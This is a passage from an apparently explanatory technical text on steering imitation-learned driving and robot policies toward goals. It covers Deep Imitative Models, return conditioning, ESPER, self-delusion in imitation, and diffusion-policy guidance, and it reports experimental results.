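The planner could instead move the positions directly, but shifting one position by half a metre while its neighbours stay still puts a kink in the path. Changing one random number bends the rest of the path with it. Rhinehart and colleagues expected searching over random numbers to work better for numerical reasons, though they did not formally compare the two.

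This kind of search finds a path that scores better than similar paths, but it may not be the best one overall. If the first random path turns left and the goal is on the right, every small change may lower the score, even though a good right turn exists. In some tests, Rhinehart and colleagues planned to several waypoints separately and kept the best result, which gives the search more than one chance to find a good path.

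### Results in CARLA

The first tests took place in two towns in the CARLA simulator, with no other vehicles or pedestrians. The network learned from 7,000 paths taken from 19 hours of driving in one of the towns. On each test trip, the car had to reach the road location farthest from its start without a collision.

Rhinehart and colleagues compared their method with three baselines that each leave out part of it. The first passed the waypoints straight to the feedback controller without planning a path. The second, a goal-conditioned imitation network, received the next waypoint and predicted where the car should be one second later. The third, a model-based planner, had learned how the car moves but not how experts drive, and it searched over five steering angles for an obstacle-free path to the waypoint. The table gives the results in the training town.

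| Method | Trips completed | Time in wrong lane | Time off road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller only | 0 of 10 | 18.6% | 12.1% |
| Goal-conditioned imitation | 5 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.32% |
| Model-based planner | 10 of 10 | 9.3% | 0.82% |
| Deep Imitative Model | 10 of 10 | 0.0% | 0.00% |

The model-based planner completed as many trips as the Deep Imitative Model, so the imitation prior was not needed to reach the destination, but it did make the driving more lawful. The model-based planner treated all free space as equally usable and spent almost a tenth of its time in the wrong lane. The imitation network kept to its lane but struggled at corners, where it had to avoid the kerb without planning a path round it.

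In the second town, which none of the networks had seen, the imitation network completed two trips and the model-based planner completed seven. The Deep Imitative Model completed eight of ten there, in runs later used as a baseline for the pothole test. A difference of one trip is too small to rank the two planners on success, but they differed more in lane-keeping. The model-based planner spent 12% of the time in the wrong lane, compared with about 1% for the Deep Imitative Model.

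For tests with traffic, Rhinehart and colleagues recorded about 25 hours of driving among 100 other vehicles, in more than 900 episodes of 100 seconds each, which gave them 60,701 training scenes. The expert was CARLA's autopilot, a rule-based program, so the results are weak evidence about imitating people, whose driving habits are more varied. They report on their project page that the method substantially outperformed six imitation methods and one planning method in traffic. The planning method failed mainly because it assumed that other vehicles would keep a constant velocity and because it could not detect lanes. It sometimes drifted into the opposite lane and met an oncoming car that it had not predicted.

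In one variant, Rhinehart and colleagues steered the car at traffic lights by changing only its goals. When the light was red, the route planner removed every waypoint more than five metres away. When the light was green, it removed the near waypoints so that the car would move off. The car had already learned from the recordings to stop at most red lights. The variant made it better at stopping for them, but the other measures barely changed.

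These are simulator results from 2018 to 2020, and the early ones are based on ten trips per town. They are good evidence that one frozen network can drive to many destinations, but too limited to estimate reliably how often such a car would crash.

### When the goal is wrong

An imitation prior should help catch a route planner's mistakes, because it gives a low score to a path that runs into a hedge. Rhinehart and colleagues tested this by adding a decoy for every correct waypoint, displaced at random with a standard deviation of eight metres. The planner used the Gaussian mixture, so it could head for whichever waypoint gave the best total score.

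The car completed four of ten trips in the training town and five of ten in the new one. Rhinehart and colleagues nevertheless called the planner surprisingly robust, because it usually made dozens or hundreds of plans before a decoy made it fail. Their averages imply about one failure per 140 plans in the training town and one per 110 in the new town. A single plan was therefore over 99% reliable, but a successful trip took about 80 to 160 plans, so the small risk from each plan accumulated over the trip.

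The planner had trouble at junctions, where a decoy waypoint sometimes landed on a real road that was not part of the route. The imitation prior can't rule out such a waypoint, because an expert might well have driven there. The prior protects only against goals that require unusual driving, so if a "left" command is mistaken for "right", the car will make a normal right turn.

Another test put every waypoint on the wrong side of the road, where the expert had never driven. The car completed all ten trips in the training town and seven in the new town, and it spent 0.3% and 3.2% of its time in the wrong lane, respectively. But Rhinehart and colleagues had increased the tolerance beforehand to suit the bad waypoints.

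A simplified case shows why the tolerance matters so much. Suppose that a waypoint lies 3.5 metres to the left of the correct lane's centre, and that the imitation prior for the end point is a bell curve around that centre with a variance of 0.25 square metres. The best end point is then

$$3.5\times\frac{0.25}{0.25+\epsilon}$$

metres to the left. With a tolerance of 5, the path ends 17 centimetres from the centre of the correct lane. With a tolerance of 0.25 it ends 1.75 metres away, roughly on the line between the lanes, and with 0.01 it ends almost on the waypoint, facing any oncoming traffic.

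The same large tolerance would also weaken the influence of a sensible but unusual request, such as moving over to leave room for an ambulance. The planner can't distinguish an error from an intentional exception, since both appear as a waypoint where experts rarely drive. Someone has to decide in advance how much to trust the goals. Rhinehart and colleagues could do so because they knew their goals were wrong.

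### The price of avoiding potholes

The pothole test used a reward term that nobody had planned for during training. Rhinehart and colleagues placed simulated potholes, each two metres wide, on the right side of the lane about 15 metres before each waypoint. The recordings contained no potholes and no examples of drivers avoiding them. At deployment, the planner received a map with a high cost at each pothole, blurred at the edges so that the search had a slope to follow. The total score became

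$$\log q(s_{1:T}\mid\phi) - \frac{\lVert g-s_T\rVert^2}{2\epsilon} - \sum_t c(s_t)$$

with the constant left out. The car drove ten trips in each town with the cost map and ten without it.

| Town and planner | Potholes hit | Trips completed | Time in wrong lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, no cost map | 177 of 230 | 9 of 10 | 0.06% |
| Training town, cost map | 10 of 230 | 9 of 10 | 1.53% |
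| New town, no cost map | 82 of 154 | 8 of 10 | 1.03% |
| New town, cost map | 35 of 154 | 7 of 10 | 1.53% |

The cost map reduced the share of potholes the car hit from 77% to 4% in the training town and from 53% to 23% in the new town.

The change in success rate is harder to determine because the baselines differ between versions of the paper. The table above shows no loss in the training town and one lost trip in the new town. The final version uses a baseline that completed every trip, so success falls from 100% to 90% in the training town and from 100% to 70% in the new one. Even the larger drop could be due to chance, because if the cost map made no difference, three failures among twenty trips would all fall in the same group of ten about one time in five.

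The car avoided potholes by driving closer to the centre line, and it sometimes crossed into the opposite lane. In the training town, its time in the wrong lane rose from 0.06% to 1.53%. The roads were empty, so crossing the line could not cause a head-on collision, but on a busy road it might be worse than hitting the pothole.

Suppose the imitation prior over sideways shifts is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. A shift of one metre then carries a penalty of 5.6 points, and a shift of 2.5 metres, far enough to enter the opposite lane, carries a penalty of 34.7. If the penalty for hitting a pothole is 20 points, the planner shifts by a metre when that is enough to avoid it, but drives through the pothole when avoiding it would take 2.5 metres. If the user raises the pothole penalty to 50 points, the planner enters the opposite lane to avoid it.

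The cost map doesn't include oncoming cars. Only the imitation prior penalizes plans that cross in front of them, and a large enough pothole cost will outweigh it. A user who wants to keep the car out of the opposite lane has to add a separate cost for entering it or forbid entering it. Tests of a new reward term should therefore measure whether other aspects of driving get worse, as well as what the term improves.

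### What an overseer can learn from the plan

An overseer can compare a plan's goal score with its imitation prior before the car moves. A good goal score with a low prior means that the car can reach the target only by driving in a way that experts seldom do. A high prior with a poor goal score means that the planned driving is normal but the car will miss the target. A network that maps camera images straight to steering angles provides neither score.

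However, the path is only a forecast of the car's movements. The controller follows the beginning of the path, and then the planner replaces the rest. A trip can involve more than a hundred plans, and an overseer who approves one has not approved the next.

The scores are also hard to interpret on their own, because the size of a log density depends on the units. Over about 8,000 planning rounds in traffic, the chosen plans had an average log imitation prior of 104 and an average log goal likelihood of −4. Rhinehart and colleagues conclude that the prior mostly dominated the final score and the goal had a moderate influence. But if positions were measured in centimetres instead of metres, the average log prior would fall by 368 points and the planner would choose the same paths. It is more useful to compare the scores of different plans for the same scene.

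Rhinehart and colleagues tested a simple threshold for automatically flagging unreliable plans. Using recordings set aside for this purpose, they planned paths to the places where the expert had gone and calculated the average total score. They counted a later plan as unreliable if it scored more than one standard deviation below that average. They applied this rule to 1,650 new scenes.

| Target of the plan | Plans rated reliable |
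|---|---|
| Where the expert actually went | 89.4% |
| A route waypoint 20 metres ahead | 73.8% |
| The same waypoint, moved 2.5 metres off the road | 2.5% |

If half the targets are places where the expert went and half are off the road, the check catches 97.5% of the off-road targets, and 90.2% of its alarms are correct. Real route planners make far fewer mistakes. If only one target in a hundred were off the road, the check would still catch nearly all the off-road targets, but about eleven of every twelve alarms would be false. It also rejects more than a quarter of the route waypoints the car uses on a normal trip.

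Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the car could stop when no plan reaches the threshold. With this threshold, a car that considered one waypoint at a time would stop far too often. Planning to several waypoints at once should help, because only one of them needs a plan that reaches the threshold.

The off-road targets are also an easy test, because the scenes resemble the training data and only the target is wrong. The score did much worse in unfamiliar scenes, where *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) found that it gave no useful warning of crashes.

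### What the method needs, and what came after it

The method needs a network that can calculate the density of any path and a user who can express every request as a position or a cost on positions. "Turn left here" is easy to express this way, but "drive as if there were a baby in the back" is harder.

The method depends just as much on the rest of the driving system. Filos and colleagues, who built on it, say it assumes a controller that can follow the planned positions, a navigation system that supplies goals, and perfect knowledge of where the car is. They consider these assumptions harmless for many robots. But if the car's estimate of its position is off by the width of a lane, every correct waypoint ends up on the wrong side of the road. In the experiments, the car handled waypoints on the wrong side of the road well, but only after someone had adjusted the tolerance for them.

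Later researchers mostly kept the sum of an imitation score and a goal score but changed other parts of the method. For example, Filos and colleagues replaced the single network with several, so that the planner could take differences among their outputs into account.

A Deep Imitative Model chooses a fixed series of positions, which works poorly for turning left across oncoming traffic because the car has to commit to going or waiting before it knows whether the other driver will slow down. In *Contingencies from Observations*, Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021) kept the same general kind of network, but their planner chose a rule for responding to the other driver, such as going if the driver yields and waiting otherwise. On a set of CARLA scenarios that they designed around such interactions, planners that could not make conditional plans failed, including several leading learned ones.

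*Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (2026) replaces the gradient search with repeated sampling. The goal is an image of the destination. The planner proposes 256 sequences of steering and throttle commands, uses a learned world model to predict where each one leads, and bases its next proposals on the best 32. It repeats this 12 times. The search begins from a learned prior over actions, which also penalizes sequences unlike the training data.

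This search only needs to compare predicted outcomes, so the goal score doesn't need a gradient. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the planner reached its goal 88.8% of the time without the prior, and adding the prior raised this by 10.5 percentage points with the same search effort. In Rhinehart and colleagues' experiments, the planner without an imitation prior already completed every trip in the training town, so a prior couldn't raise the success rate there. The prior may have raised it in MetaDrive by helping a limited search find good plans, but the experiment did not separate the prior's effect on where the search started from its effect on how it scored plans.

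The early results came from imitating a simulated autopilot, but later work uses recordings of real driving. In *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, researchers at Waymo trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The policy follows a goal route, and it handled artificial test scenarios with goals that had never come up on the road. The researchers also propose using it as a prior for a planner, the role the imitation network plays in a Deep Imitative Model. But their policy learned to follow routes during training, so the car doesn't need a search to work out how to reach a goal.

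## Policies trained to take a goal as input

A Deep Imitative Model searches for a new plan whenever the goal changes. Engineers who know in advance what users will request can avoid this search by training the network to take the request as an input alongside the camera image. At deployment, the user sets the request and the network produces an action in a single pass.

Behaviour cloning needs only a small change. Each training example now contains an observation $o_i$, a command $c_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the demonstrator took:

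$$\min_\theta \sum_i \ell(F(o_i, c_i;\theta), a_i)$$

When Codevilla and colleagues recorded driving in CARLA, the driver pressed a button on the steering wheel to signal the next move as soon as it was clear. The four possible commands were to follow the road, or to turn left, go straight or turn right at the next junction.

Training doesn't force a network to use the command, since the image alone is enough to predict most of the actions in a drive. Codevilla and colleagues therefore built a version with a separate output module for each command and used the command to select the module. A version that took the command as an ordinary input had a trip completion rate 10 percentage points lower in the training town and 12 points lower in the new one. On a small robotic truck, the modular version missed no turns on a route with 14 junctions, while the other version missed 11%. However, every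 new command needs its own module and recordings to train it.

### What can serve as the input

The form in which a goal is given strongly affects how well a policy can follow it. Codevilla and colleagues also trained a network that received an arrow pointing to the destination, which was always accurate in both training and testing. It completed 24% of trips in the training town, barely more than the 20% for a network given no goal. The network had not learned to convert a direction into a series of turns, and the car eventually left the road, heading straight for its destination.

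Other inputs need less work from the demonstrator:

| Input | Where the training label comes from | A request at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The driver presses a button | Turn left at the next junction |
| Future observation | A program copies it from later in the same recording | An image of the destination |
| Language | A person or another model describes the recording | "Put the carrot in the pot" |
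| Return | A program adds up the rewards that followed | A total reward of 5 |

Relabelling uses a later observation in a recording as the goal for the steps before it. If a recording ends at the station, a program labels every step in it as an example of how to reach the station, even if the driver was lost. Any later observation can be the goal, not only the last one, so a recording of 100 steps yields 4,950 pairs of a step and a later observation. Relabelling requires no human labelling, but the program labels every detour as a good way to reach the place where the detour ended.

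Decision Transformer (2021) predicts the next action from the task history and the return, which is the total reward from the current step to the end of the task. The user sets a target return at the start, and a program subtracts each reward as it arrives, so a target of 10 becomes 7 after a reward of 3. *RvS* (2021) treats both goals and returns as outcomes. Its policy predicts the action that goes with a given situation and outcome.

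A user who can't describe a goal may be able to demonstrate it. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) infer a goal from one demonstration and pass it to a policy that accepts goals. Their method accounts for how hard each goal is to reach, because otherwise it can misjudge what the demonstrator wanted. However, their policy learns by practising on goals that a program generates instead of from demonstrations, so it has no demonstrators' habits to preserve.

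### A goal likelihood learned from recordings

Given unlimited data, a policy conditioned on a return $g$ learns the distribution

$$\pi(a\mid s,g) = q(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

as Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) show in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* This is Bayes' rule again, with $q$ as the demonstrators' habits and $P(g\mid s,a)$ as a goal likelihood. In a Deep Imitative Model, someone writes the goal likelihood at deployment. Here, training estimates it from how often each action led to that return in the recordings.

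With a learned likelihood, the user doesn't have to write a formula or tune a tolerance. It can also cover requests that are hard to express as positions, such as gentle driving, if someone labels the recordings for those qualities. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes policies that take several returns as input, so a user can set a separate target for each objective.

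But nobody can edit this likelihood after training. A command-driven network has no input for a map of potholes, and "left" means whatever drivers did after pressing the left button. If they always pressed it within 30 metres of a junction, the recordings contain no examples of how to respond to a command that comes 200 metres early. A passenger might also ask for a turn where there is no road. *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (2019) therefore distinguishes the command a driver issues from the one the vehicle should execute.

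### Strengthening the input

A network may respond to its goal input, but too weakly. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed a remedy for diffusion models that generate images. During training, a program blanks out the input in a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with the input and without it. At each noise-removal step, the program runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

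$$\tilde\epsilon(z,c) = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c) - w\,\epsilon(z)$$

Here $z$ is the half-finished output, $c$ is the input command, $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise and $w$ is the steering strength. If the prediction is 0.4 with the command and 0.1 without it, a strength of 2 gives 1.0. A strength of 0 leaves the prediction at 0.4.

In the ideal case, this produces samples from

$$\tilde p(z\mid c) \propto p(z\mid c)\left(\frac{p(z\mid c)}{p(z)}\right)^{w}$$

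The fraction is proportional to $p(c\mid z)$, the probability of the command given the output. So the network's two predictions combine to give a goal likelihood, and $w$ sets how much extra weight it gets.

Suppose a car responds only partly to the command "right", and that it mounts the kerb slightly more often on right turns. The ideal formula gives these probabilities:

| Action | No command | "Right", $w=0$ | $w=1$ | $w=10$ |
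|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 70% | 30% | 1.7% | Almost 0% |
| Straight | 24.99% | 9.8% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| Right | 5% | 60% | 97.2% | 64.5% |
| Mounting the kerb | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 35.5% |

A little guidance corrects the policy's weak response to the command. Too much makes the policy favour mounting the kerb over a normal right turn, because the command makes mounting the kerb 20 times as likely and a normal turn only 12 times as likely. Strong guidance favours the actions whose probability the command raises most, which are not necessarily the best ways to carry it out.

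Ho and Salimans saw a similar pattern in a toy example with three classes, where stronger guidance pushed each class away from the others and into a smaller region. In their image models, more guidance improved individual samples but made them less varied. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the same tradeoff, in which outputs match the request better but differ less from one another. This evidence comes from images, where an exaggerated example does no physical harm.

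Guidance also can't make the policy follow a command whose meaning the network never learned. It amplifies the difference that the command makes to the prediction, so if the command makes no difference, changing $w$ has no effect.

### Asking for a lucky result

Conditioning on a return can fail when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, and a gamble gives 5 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. A user who wants the best result might ask for a return of 5. Only the gamble ever produced that return in the recordings, so the policy gambles every time and averages 0.5, less than the 1 it would get from the safe action. More data would not help, because the network has correctly learned which action goes with a return of 5.

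A driving policy that takes an arrival time as its goal could make this mistake. Drivers who overtook on a blind bend and met nobody arrived early, so their recordings become examples of how to arrive early. Recordings of drivers who overtook there and met an oncoming lorry have a different label, so they are not among those examples.

Asking for 1 instead of 5 solves the problem in the gamble, but a lower target doesn't always work. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions that the demonstrators choose equally often. One always gives a return of 1, while another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A third of the recordings with a return of exactly 1 therefore come from the second action, so a policy given a target of 1 picks that action a third of the time and averages −0.17.

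Sometimes no target return makes the policy act optimally. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, a good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad action does so with probability 0.1, but demonstrators choose the good action only 10% of the time. Both actions therefore produce successes equally often in the demonstrations, since 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, while always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Conditioning on 0, the only other possible return, gives a worse result.

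Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning works under three conditions: the recordings include the target return, actions nearly always have the same result, and the target falls by each reward received. With unlimited data and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the average return then falls short of the target by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the chance that an action has an unusual result, $\alpha$ is the share of recordings that reached the target and $H$ is the number of steps. For a task of ten steps in which $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and one recording in ten reached the target, the bound is 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one recording in a thousand reached it, the bound is about 100 and guarantees nothing. An ambitious target is therefore risky even in a world with little randomness.

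Even without randomness, a return-conditioned policy can fail to combine parts of different recordings. Suppose some drivers start from home and cross a bridge, but then always take the wrong road. Others start at the harbour, cross the same bridge and reach the hospital. A method that learns a value function can join the two halves into a route from home to the hospital. A return-conditioned policy can fail to find this route because no recorded trip from home reaches the hospital.

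This weakness appeared in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments. Methods based on value functions did better than return conditioning on most of the standard datasets, especially in mazes where success required joining parts of different recordings. Decision Transformer, which uses return conditioning, did better than both of them on a pen-handling task with only 25 human demonstrations, all of fairly high quality. Return conditioning therefore suits predictable tasks with good demonstrators, but many driving decisions are harder to predict because they depend on what other people do.

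### Removing luck from the label

Paster and colleagues' repair, ESPER, replaces the return that a recording happened to earn with the average return for that kind of behaviour:

1. A network sorts the recordings into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help predict the demonstrator's actions and penalises clusters that help predict how the world responds.
2. Another network estimates the average return in each cluster.
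3. The policy trains on these averages instead of the original returns.

In the gambling example, sorting by action would give the safe action a label of 1 and the gamble a label of 0.5. No training label would then be 5, and a user who asks for a return of 1 would get the safe action.

On a gambling task created by its developers, ESPER averaged 1.0, the best possible score, while Decision Transformer averaged −0.02. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, ESPER won 81% of the time, compared with 57% for Decision Transformer and 70% for a strong method based on value functions. Training Decision Transformer on all the recordings (five million steps) instead of 5% of them made no difference.

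ESPER needs a good model of how the world responds, and its two training objectives oppose each other, which can make training unstable. Paster and colleagues tested it only with returns as goals. An average may be a poor label for other kinds of goals, such as photographs of places a car should drive to, because the average of two photographs doesn't show a real place.

### Treating its own actions as evidence

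Demonstrators sometimes know things that the recordings omit. Suppose drivers who heard on the radio that a mountain pass was open took it and arrived early, while those who heard it was closed drove around it. Everyone who took the pass found it open, so a policy conditioned on early arrival will take the pass even when it is closed. The drivers arrived early because they had information that the policy lacks, not because they were lucky.

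Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, trace this error to a confusion between predicting an expert and acting in the expert's place. An expert's action is evidence about what the expert knew. A model trained on recordings of experts treats its own actions as the same kind of evidence, even when it chose them at random and they don't show what an expert knew. They call the result self-delusion.

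Their demonstration uses five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A model imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best. Suppose it chooses machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to 7.7%. But if the model counts its own choice as the expert's, that choice first raises the probability to 60%, and the loss lowers it only to 33%. The model is now more likely to choose machine 3 than before, even though it lost.

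In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, the model that counted its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine. When Ortega and colleagues made it learn only from the payouts, it found the best machine in all three runs.

A related error arises when the camera's view includes a dashboard brake light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that a hazard on the road makes the expert brake and also turns on the light. An imitator may then learn to brake whenever the light is already on.

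The damage is small when observations reveal what the demonstrator knew, such as when a road sign shows that the pass is closed. Otherwise, Ortega and colleagues recommend a training method much like DAgger, with an expert who knows the hidden facts. They say that learning the same thing from recordings alone is an open problem, unless engineers make assumptions about what the demonstrators knew.

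In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) show that retraining a model on its own attempts can reduce its false expectation of success without an expert. They built a game where a player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches. The recorded experts knew the whole code, but the model could learn only ten of the settings because the other five changed from game to game. It still predicted that its guesses would open the lock, as the experts' choices always had. Training on its own games, with the failures labelled, cut a measure of this false expectation from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate stayed at about 17% because it still could not know the other five settings.

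They also identify a similar error about future actions. In a game with three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners start with a heart, because few who start with a diamond go on to choose two more. A model trained on these players' games and conditioned on winning also starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. It would do better to start with a diamond, since it would then always choose the other two, but its first choice is based on how a random player would continue.

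Repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games raises the probability of starting with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on the best strategy in games of this general kind. When a model conditioned on winning moved first in noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83.

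### Requests outside the training data

A goal input is least reliable for requests that the training examples don't cover. In tests of DynaGuide, a method for steering diffusion policies, a goal-conditioned policy was nearly perfect on the goals it had trained on but succeeded less than 10% of the time on loosely specified goals.

Language seems to offer a way to give a policy new goals, since people can combine familiar words into new requests. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which engineers build by training a model of images and text to output robot actions. But these models can accept an instruction without following it. Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, asked a robot running one such model, π0-FAST, to put a green cube in a bowl and, in other trials, a long blue block. The robot picked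 up the wrong object every time.

They corrected it with a keyboard. π0-FAST writes each short movement as a series of tokens, from its overall shape to its fine details. When the user presses a direction key, a program replaces the first few tokens with tokens for movement in that direction, and the network completes the rest. This raised success on both requests from 0% to 100%, with fewer than a quarter of the tokens coming from the user. It worked because the policy could already pick up the right object and had only failed to connect the words with it.

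Chen and colleagues address that gap by training their Steerable Policies on six kinds of command: whole tasks, subtasks, simple motions such as "move left", paths for the gripper to follow in the camera image, points in the image, and combinations of these. To produce the commands, other models track the objects and the gripper through existing recordings, split each recording into subtasks and describe each subtask in several ways. This turned about 38,000 task descriptions into nearly two million commands. During training, a program randomly picks one of the matching commands for each frame.

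The new commands let a user avoid words that the policy doesn't know. For example, a robot that has never encountered the word "watermelon" may still be able to grasp the object at a given point in the image. When a person issued the commands at least two seconds apart, the robot completed nearly every task. Points and paths worked best for unfamiliar objects, and simple motions for tasks that involved left and right.

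Chen and colleagues then replaced the person with a second model that reasons about the scene and issues commands. This system succeeded on 84.6% of trials with the policy OpenVLA, compared with 50.5% for ordinary OpenVLA. With the newer π0.5, the success rate rose from 61.3% to 83.7%. These gains combine the effects of the wider vocabulary and the second model.

Another experiment separates the two more clearly. An off-the-shelf model, Gemini 3.0, directed the robot through longer tasks. The robot completed 64% of the steps when Gemini could use only subtask commands and 84% when it could use several kinds of command. In one run with only subtask commands, Gemini commanded the robot to grasp a screw, but the robot picked up a piece of corn. Gemini could only command it to release the corn and try again. The robot then picked up the corn a second time, and after that a mushroom. A command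 to move up and left might have stopped it from repeating the mistake.

Even these commands get their meaning from the recordings. A robot with an empty gripper that is given the command "move left" tends to move left and down, towards something it could pick up, because that is what usually followed in the data. This often helps, but the robot may reach for the wrong object if there are two on that side. Chen and colleagues also note that their method can't easily work with LIBERO, a robot dataset in which the demonstrations of each task are nearly identical. Relabelling can give a more useful name only to behaviour that some demonstrator has performed.

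## Adding a reward while a diffusion policy generates its actions

A goal input works only for the kinds of requests that engineers planned for. A program can steer a diffusion policy toward other goals after training by pushing each action sequence toward the goal at every one of the many small steps that generate it. This technique, called guidance, doesn't change the policy's weights and works with any goal that someone can score with a smooth function.

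Guidance came from image generation. For what became known as classifier guidance, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) trained a classifier to recognise the content of noisy images, then used its gradient to push half-finished images towards a chosen class. Janner and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to planning with Diffuser, which generates a whole plan by removing noise while the gradient of a predicted reward pushes the plan towards higher returns. Most later robot methods keep this mechanism. Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues (2026) point out in *VG-Steer* that they differ mainly in the source of the guidance.

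### One step of noise removal

The policy starts with an action sequence $x_K$ made of random numbers and improves it over $K$ steps. At each step, the network estimates how much noise the sequence still contains, given the camera image. The program removes part of that noise, usually adds a little fresh noise, and passes the result to the next step. Wang and colleagues add the gradient of a cost to the noise estimate:

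$$x_{k-1} = \alpha_k\Big(x_k - \gamma_k\big[\epsilon(x_k,k) + \lambda_k\nabla c(x_k)\big]\Big) + \sigma_k\eta$$

Here $\epsilon(x_k,k)$ is the network's noise estimate, $c$ is the cost (such as the distance from a target), and $\eta$ is the fresh noise. $\lambda_k$ is the steering strength, and setting it to 0 gives the original policy. The remaining constants follow a fixed schedule.

Suppose one number in a half-finished plan puts the car 1 metre to the right of the lane's centre, and the network's noise estimate for it is 2. The passenger's target is 3 metres to the right, and the cost is half the squared distance to it, so the gradient is −2. With $\alpha$ = 1, $\gamma$ = 0.1 and no fresh noise, the step without guidance moves the car to 0.8 metres. A guidance strength of 0.5 moves it to 0.9 metres, and a strength of 1.5 reverses the direction of the step, moving the car to 1.1 metres.

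The network then makes a new estimate for the whole plan, so it can adapt the rest of the path to the push, which would not happen if a finished path were simply shifted. *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) shows this in a two-dimensional simulation where an agent has almost reached a yellow square and the user asks for a blue one. In the early, noisy steps, the network's estimate points to the yellow square while the guidance points to the blue one. Once their sum has turned the plan towards the blue square, both point the same way and complete the path together.

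### Why plain guidance drifts

The network's noise estimate is, up to scale, the negative gradient of the log probability of a noisy plan. Adding the gradient of a cost to this estimate should therefore lead to the tilted distribution, which multiplies the policy's probabilities by a score for the goal, but only if the plan takes many steps at each noise level. Plain guidance takes one step before moving to the next level, where the distribution is different. Drawing on earlier work about combining diffusion models, Wang and colleagues say the resulting samples approximate a weighted sum of the policy's distribution and the one defined by the goal score, instead of their product.

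The difference is large when a plan suits the goal but not the policy. Suppose the passenger wants to reach a point in the right-hand road, and the car could get there by turning normally or by cutting across the pavement:

| Plan | Base policy | Goal alone | Equal-weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Right turn on the road | 5% | 50% | 27.5% | 100% |
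| Right turn across the pavement | 0% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

The sum sends the car across the pavement a quarter of the time, although no demonstrator ever drove there. The product rules this out.

According to Du and Song, a strong push can produce a half-finished plan unlike any in the network's training data. The network's next noise estimate is then wrong, which moves the plan further from that data, and the errors compound over the remaining steps.

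Wang and colleagues' remedy, stochastic sampling, runs several rounds at each noise level before moving to the next. In each round, the program uses the network and the guidance to predict a finished plan, then adds noise to return it to the same level. The change takes four lines of code, but with four rounds per level, the network must run four times as often.

A test in a simulated maze compared plain guidance with stochastic sampling, using a policy trained on collision-free walks. Users' sketches, some of which ran through walls, steered the policy from 100 starting points. Unsteered paths averaged 0.28 units from the sketch, and 1% of them hit a wall. Plain guidance reduced the distance to 0.18 but raised collisions to 6%. Stochastic sampling reduced the distance to 0.12 and kept collisions at 1%, even though its steering strength was three times as high.

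Repetition leaves another error in place, because the cost applies to a half-finished plan when only the finished one matters. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy*, derive the exact push for policies that generate actions through a continuous random process. If the cost depends only on the finished plan, the push is proportional to the gradient of $\log u$, where

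$$u(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-c(\text{finished plan})}\mid x\big]$$

is an average over all the ways the unsteered policy might complete the half-finished plan $x$. This is the same look-ahead average that a value function supplies. For example, if half the completions avoid an obstacle at no cost and the other half hit it at a cost of 10, $u$ is about 0.5. Using the average cost of 5 would give only 0.007, as if the plan were nearly hopeless. Jiang and colleagues estimate $u$ either by simulating many completions in parallel or by training a separate network to predict it.

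### Clicks, sketches and pushes

Wang and colleagues' framework, Inference-Time Policy Steering, accepts three kinds of input from a person. A click on the camera image marks a point, and the framework penalizes the planned path by its average distance from that point. A sketch marks a whole path, and the framework penalizes the planned path's distance from it, position by position. The person can also push the robot's arm, which overwrites the start of the plan, and the policy continues from where the push ends.

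In a simulated block-stacking task, the policy had learned to pick up and place blocks in no particular order. A user in virtual reality watched the plans it generated without guidance, then sketched a movement to the block they wanted next. When the sketch guided every noise-removal step, the robot went for the right block in 86% of trials and handled a block successfully in 15%. When guidance was switched off halfway through those steps, the robot went for the right block in 83% of trials and handled a block successfully in 84%. The share of trials in which it did both rose from 15% to 67%.

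The early denoising steps determine the broad direction of a movement, and the later ones determine its details. The training movements were straight lines, but guidance at every step made the path copy the user's curved sketch. When guidance was turned off for the second half of the steps, the network straightened the path, which still led to the right block. The sketch was useful for choosing the block but not for setting the exact motion, which the policy had already learned.

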